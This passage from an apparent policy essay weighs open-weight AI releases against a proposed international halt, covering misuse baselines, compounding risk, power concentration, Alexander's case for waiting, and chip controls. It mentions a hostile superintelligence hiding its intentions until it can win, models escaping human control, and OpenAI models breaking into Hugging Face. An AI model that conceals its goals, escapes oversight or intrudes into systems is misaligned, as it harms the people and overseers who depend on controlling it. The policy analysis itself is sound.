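They applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete. Their own analysis found that open models had added little to the automated search for software flaws, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the same models. The added risk was much greater for fake sexual images, because anyone could fine-tune an image model to depict a particular person and run it on a laptop. The judgement about software flaws dates from 2024, and open models have become much better at hacking since. Casper and colleagues note that it remains unclear how much risk open models add compared with closed ones.

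The measure works for assessing misuse because a criminal picks the best tool available. If three public models can already write a convincing scam email, a fourth makes little difference. OpenAI reasoned this way about gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3, which were already public. They gave the comparison more weight than OpenAI had for earlier releases because the company could do so little after publishing the weights.

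For a halt, the trouble is that the baseline moves. Once gpt-oss is public, the next developer can use it for comparison. Suppose regulators approve any model that is at most 10% more dangerous than the best public one. After twenty such releases, the danger has grown by a factor of

1.1²⁰ ≈ 6.7,

although no single decision looked reckless. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases can compound in this way, and Tse and colleagues want developers to review the cumulative trend periodically.

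Each released model also helps people make the next one, because they can train the released model further, distil it or use it as a research assistant. Its effect on a halt therefore includes the results of work that nobody has done yet. Kapoor and colleagues don't claim to cover this. They leave AI takeover out of their analysis and say that their framework cannot account for risks nobody has thought of or weigh a release's benefits against its risks.

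A halt could still use the idea with a fixed baseline, such as the best open-weight model on the day the halt begins. Publishing another model of the same ability would then add little. Regulators would have to consider size as well as ability, because a model that matched K3 but ran on one chip would be much harder to police.

Tse and colleagues object more directly to singling out open weights. They leave loss of control off their framework's list of risks that open release makes worse, saying there is "no substantial evidence" that it does. Some of them work for Z.AI, which develops the open-weight GLM models, but the others work for Concordia AI, an independent AI safety organisation, and the group promises to add the risk if evidence appears. They may be right that an open model is no more likely than a closed one to escape human control. But halt advocates also care about what can be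 done after a model escapes, and a government can order a company to switch off a hosted model.

### Who would hold the strongest models?

Restricting open weights might entrench the companies that are already ahead. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics, including Trump administration adviser David Sacks, call this regulatory capture, meaning that safety rules end up protecting the largest firms from competitors.

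A halt could make the problem worse than ordinary regulation would. Open models now usually match what a closed model can do within a year. If a halt stopped training and banned new releases but let companies keep selling their existing models, open models would stay behind for as long as the halt lasted. A few firms would own the best models in the world, and nobody could lawfully build a rival.

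The draft treaty would also concentrate political power. Its Executive Council would initially include only the United States and China, though it might admit other countries later. The council would decide by consensus, and each member could veto decisions of the technical body that sets the detailed limits. Countries that refused to join the treaty would lose access to AI chips, while those that joined might receive security guarantees and the use of AI infrastructure for permitted work.

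Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse a system that centralises chips, monitors training and tracks researchers. They reply that the present course is more dangerous, because if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its makers, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. They say a halt would prevent that and give governments time to build institutions that could handle such power. They also point out that states already inspect nuclear plants and restrict publication of some nuclear research. They suggest shared international control, narrowly defined powers and openness about how officials use them.

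This is a strong reply for anyone who expects superintelligence soon. Publishing weaker models would be a poor check on a company that had a superintelligent one, especially since most people lack the chips to run many copies. The reply does little to reassure someone who thinks superintelligence is distant or impossible, because that person will compare the halt with an ordinary competitive market. It also leaves open what should happen to the closed models that exist when a halt begins. Governments could require their owners to sell access to everyone on equal terms, which would spread the benefits but leave the owners in control. They could also order the strongest models out of service, which would remove the owners' advantage and much of the models' usefulness.

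Scott Alexander is concerned about superintelligence, but he also takes the worry about power seriously. *Open Questions On Open Weights* suggests that open models could determine whether people enter the age of advanced AI as "free yeomen" or as corporate serfs. He thinks there are other ways to preserve that freedom, but that they are fewer and harder.

### Alexander's case for waiting

In that August 2026 essay, Alexander argues that people worried about superintelligence should not campaign against open weights. Alexander doubts that open release can last, but would let this become clear "in the normal course of things".

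According to *Open Questions On Open Weights*, most AI safety organisations have stayed quietly neutral, and Alexander knows of none that makes open weights a central issue. A few propose policies that would make open weights impossible, but they treat this as incidental damage. The proposals by PauseAI, ControlAI and MIRI's treaty drafters are of this kind. MIRI's 2024 submission is a partial exception, because in it MIRI asked for a rule about release itself.

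Alexander thinks voters resent sacrifices made to prevent a disaster but will accept almost any sacrifice after a first small disaster, as they did after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He concludes that campaigners should work on prevention only where the first warning would come too late. He puts hostile superintelligence in that category because it would hide its intentions until it was ready to win.

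Criminal hacking does not meet it. Alexander expects open models to help criminals do billions of dollars of damage, and governments to ban the models long before the internet collapses. Biological terrorism is more frightening, but the median attack by a non-state group on Wikipedia's list killed nobody. AI would make such attacks twice as effective before it made them a thousand times as effective, and a ban would follow the first deaths. Alexander concedes that attacks are rare enough, and AI progress fast enough, that there might be no attack between those two points. But AI would probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and the hacking alone should get people's attention.

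The coalition for open weights is large and convinced of its cause, and Alexander thinks fighting it now would use up all the safety movement's goodwill and still fail. Campaigners should admit that some of their policies would harm open weights, without presenting that harm as a benefit.

Events in July 2026 support this advice. Four days after the open-weights letter, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies published a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. Willison reports that OpenAI had signed the open-weights letter and that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the one on pacing. A campaign that had begun by attacking open weights might have lost the support of people like Pachocki.

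### What a ban after the warning could not undo

A government that banned open weights after a disaster could not recall the model that had caused it, or anything published while legislators were debating. Suppose the first serious warning comes from a model at level W, measured in effective pretraining compute, and the ban takes effect d years later. If open models keep improving tenfold a year, as in the estimate used earlier, the best one in circulation when the ban begins is at

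W × 10ᵈ.

If a ban takes a year, the public will have models ten times above the level at which the warning came, or about 32 times above it if the ban takes eighteen months. People who have those models can then improve them further. Waiting is safe only if the improved models are still not capable of causing the real disaster.

A late ban may well be enough for hacking. Defenders can repair the flaws that a known model finds, so an old model becomes less dangerous as software improves. The ban would also stop many casual criminals from getting the model. In biology, vaccines and other defences can take years, and a late ban would only keep the danger from growing. If AI had already made biological attacks ten times as effective when the ban arrived, they would stay at least that effective for anyone who had saved a copy of the model.

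The first response to a warning may also leave out open weights. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large providers to be able to shut down a model in a crisis. In *AI #179 Part 2*, thezvi supports the bill but points out that nobody can build such a switch into an open-weight model, and that the bill in effect exempts open models because it covers only hosted ones. The exemption is understandable because closed models caused the incident, and an attack with an open model might produce a different law.

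The warnings Alexander expects concern misuse, which is a problem for a halt because a wave of hacking could come years before open models were good at AI research, or shortly after they had started to help someone secretly build a stronger system. Alexander agrees that nobody should wait for a superintelligence to reveal itself, but counts on closed laboratories to encounter the danger first, which they could not do under a halt.

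Alexander's case is therefore more convincing as advice about campaigning than as an assurance that delay is safe. Someone can accept that an early fight over open weights would fail and still think each strong release makes a later halt harder. If a halt's limits on chips and training would stop new open models anyway, its advocates can campaign for those limits and, as Alexander recommends, be honest about the damage.

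### What one country can do alone

The United States could forbid American companies to publish capable weights or American businesses to use foreign ones. Neither rule would stop Moonshot from publishing its next model or people elsewhere from downloading it. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) describes open-weight models as a category China currently dominates, so a ban on American releases would remove the weaker part of the supply and leave users more dependent on Chinese developers. The July letter warns that early restrictions could push innovation overseas.

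thezvi sees the ban on Chinese models and American support for domestic open models as two responses to the same worry, that people will rely on Chinese software in important places. Neither would help a halt. Better American open models would make things worse from a halt advocate's point of view, since they would give everyone a stronger starting point.

A national halt would have the same weakness. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years.

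There are some signs that Chinese developers might accept limits on release. Z.AI let selected security partners test GLM-5.3 before it published the weights. Under the framework it wrote with Concordia AI, it would suspend the release of any model that crossed certain red lines, including one for loss of control. But the framework is voluntary, and a company that expects its rivals to publish has a reason to interpret the red lines loosely. A rule that also bound Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba would need the Chinese government's cooperation, as would a treaty on chips.

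### Release, chips or post-training

Governments that did agree could try to keep dangerous models out of circulation at three different points.

| Measure | What it can prevent | What it misses | What users of open models lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing strong models | New starting points for people outside the laboratories | Models already public, stolen weights and work inside the laboratories | Their own copies of newer models |
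| Control of chips | Large training runs and large-scale use of any model, open or closed | Clusters too small to find | Unmonitored use of large clusters |
| Limit on post-training | Large changes to models that predate the halt | Small training runs, scaffolding and inference | The heaviest kinds of customisation |

Scher and colleagues rely on chip controls and training limits, which would stop new frontier models whether or not their developers planned to publish the weights.

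Chips are easier to control than weights because few companies can make them and nobody can copy them over the internet. A government that misses a shipment of chips can still look for it, whereas people can copy a leaked file thousands of times. But chip controls do little about a model that is dangerous even when run on a handful of machines. Only a ban imposed before the model's release would have helped.

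Even with the other two measures in force, a ban on release would have one important use. When training stopped, the closed laboratories would hold models stronger than any the public had. Publishing one would immediately give everyone several months of progress, and no limit on training would prevent that. A ban would do little harm to users, who would keep everything they already had, but it would preserve the advantage of the firms that owned the stronger models. Limited access of the kind MIRI proposed could make up for some of the loss to researchers.

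The choice is much harder before a halt begins. Every strong model published before then leaves a future halt less margin for safety, but the losses from restricting it are immediate, while a halt benefits only if governments eventually agree to one. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will does not exist today, and propose reaching their treaty in stages, beginning with measures to build confidence and transparency. Governments could add a temporary stop on the most capable open releases once serious negotiations began. They would have to introduce it with little notice, since a developer who saw it coming could publish first.
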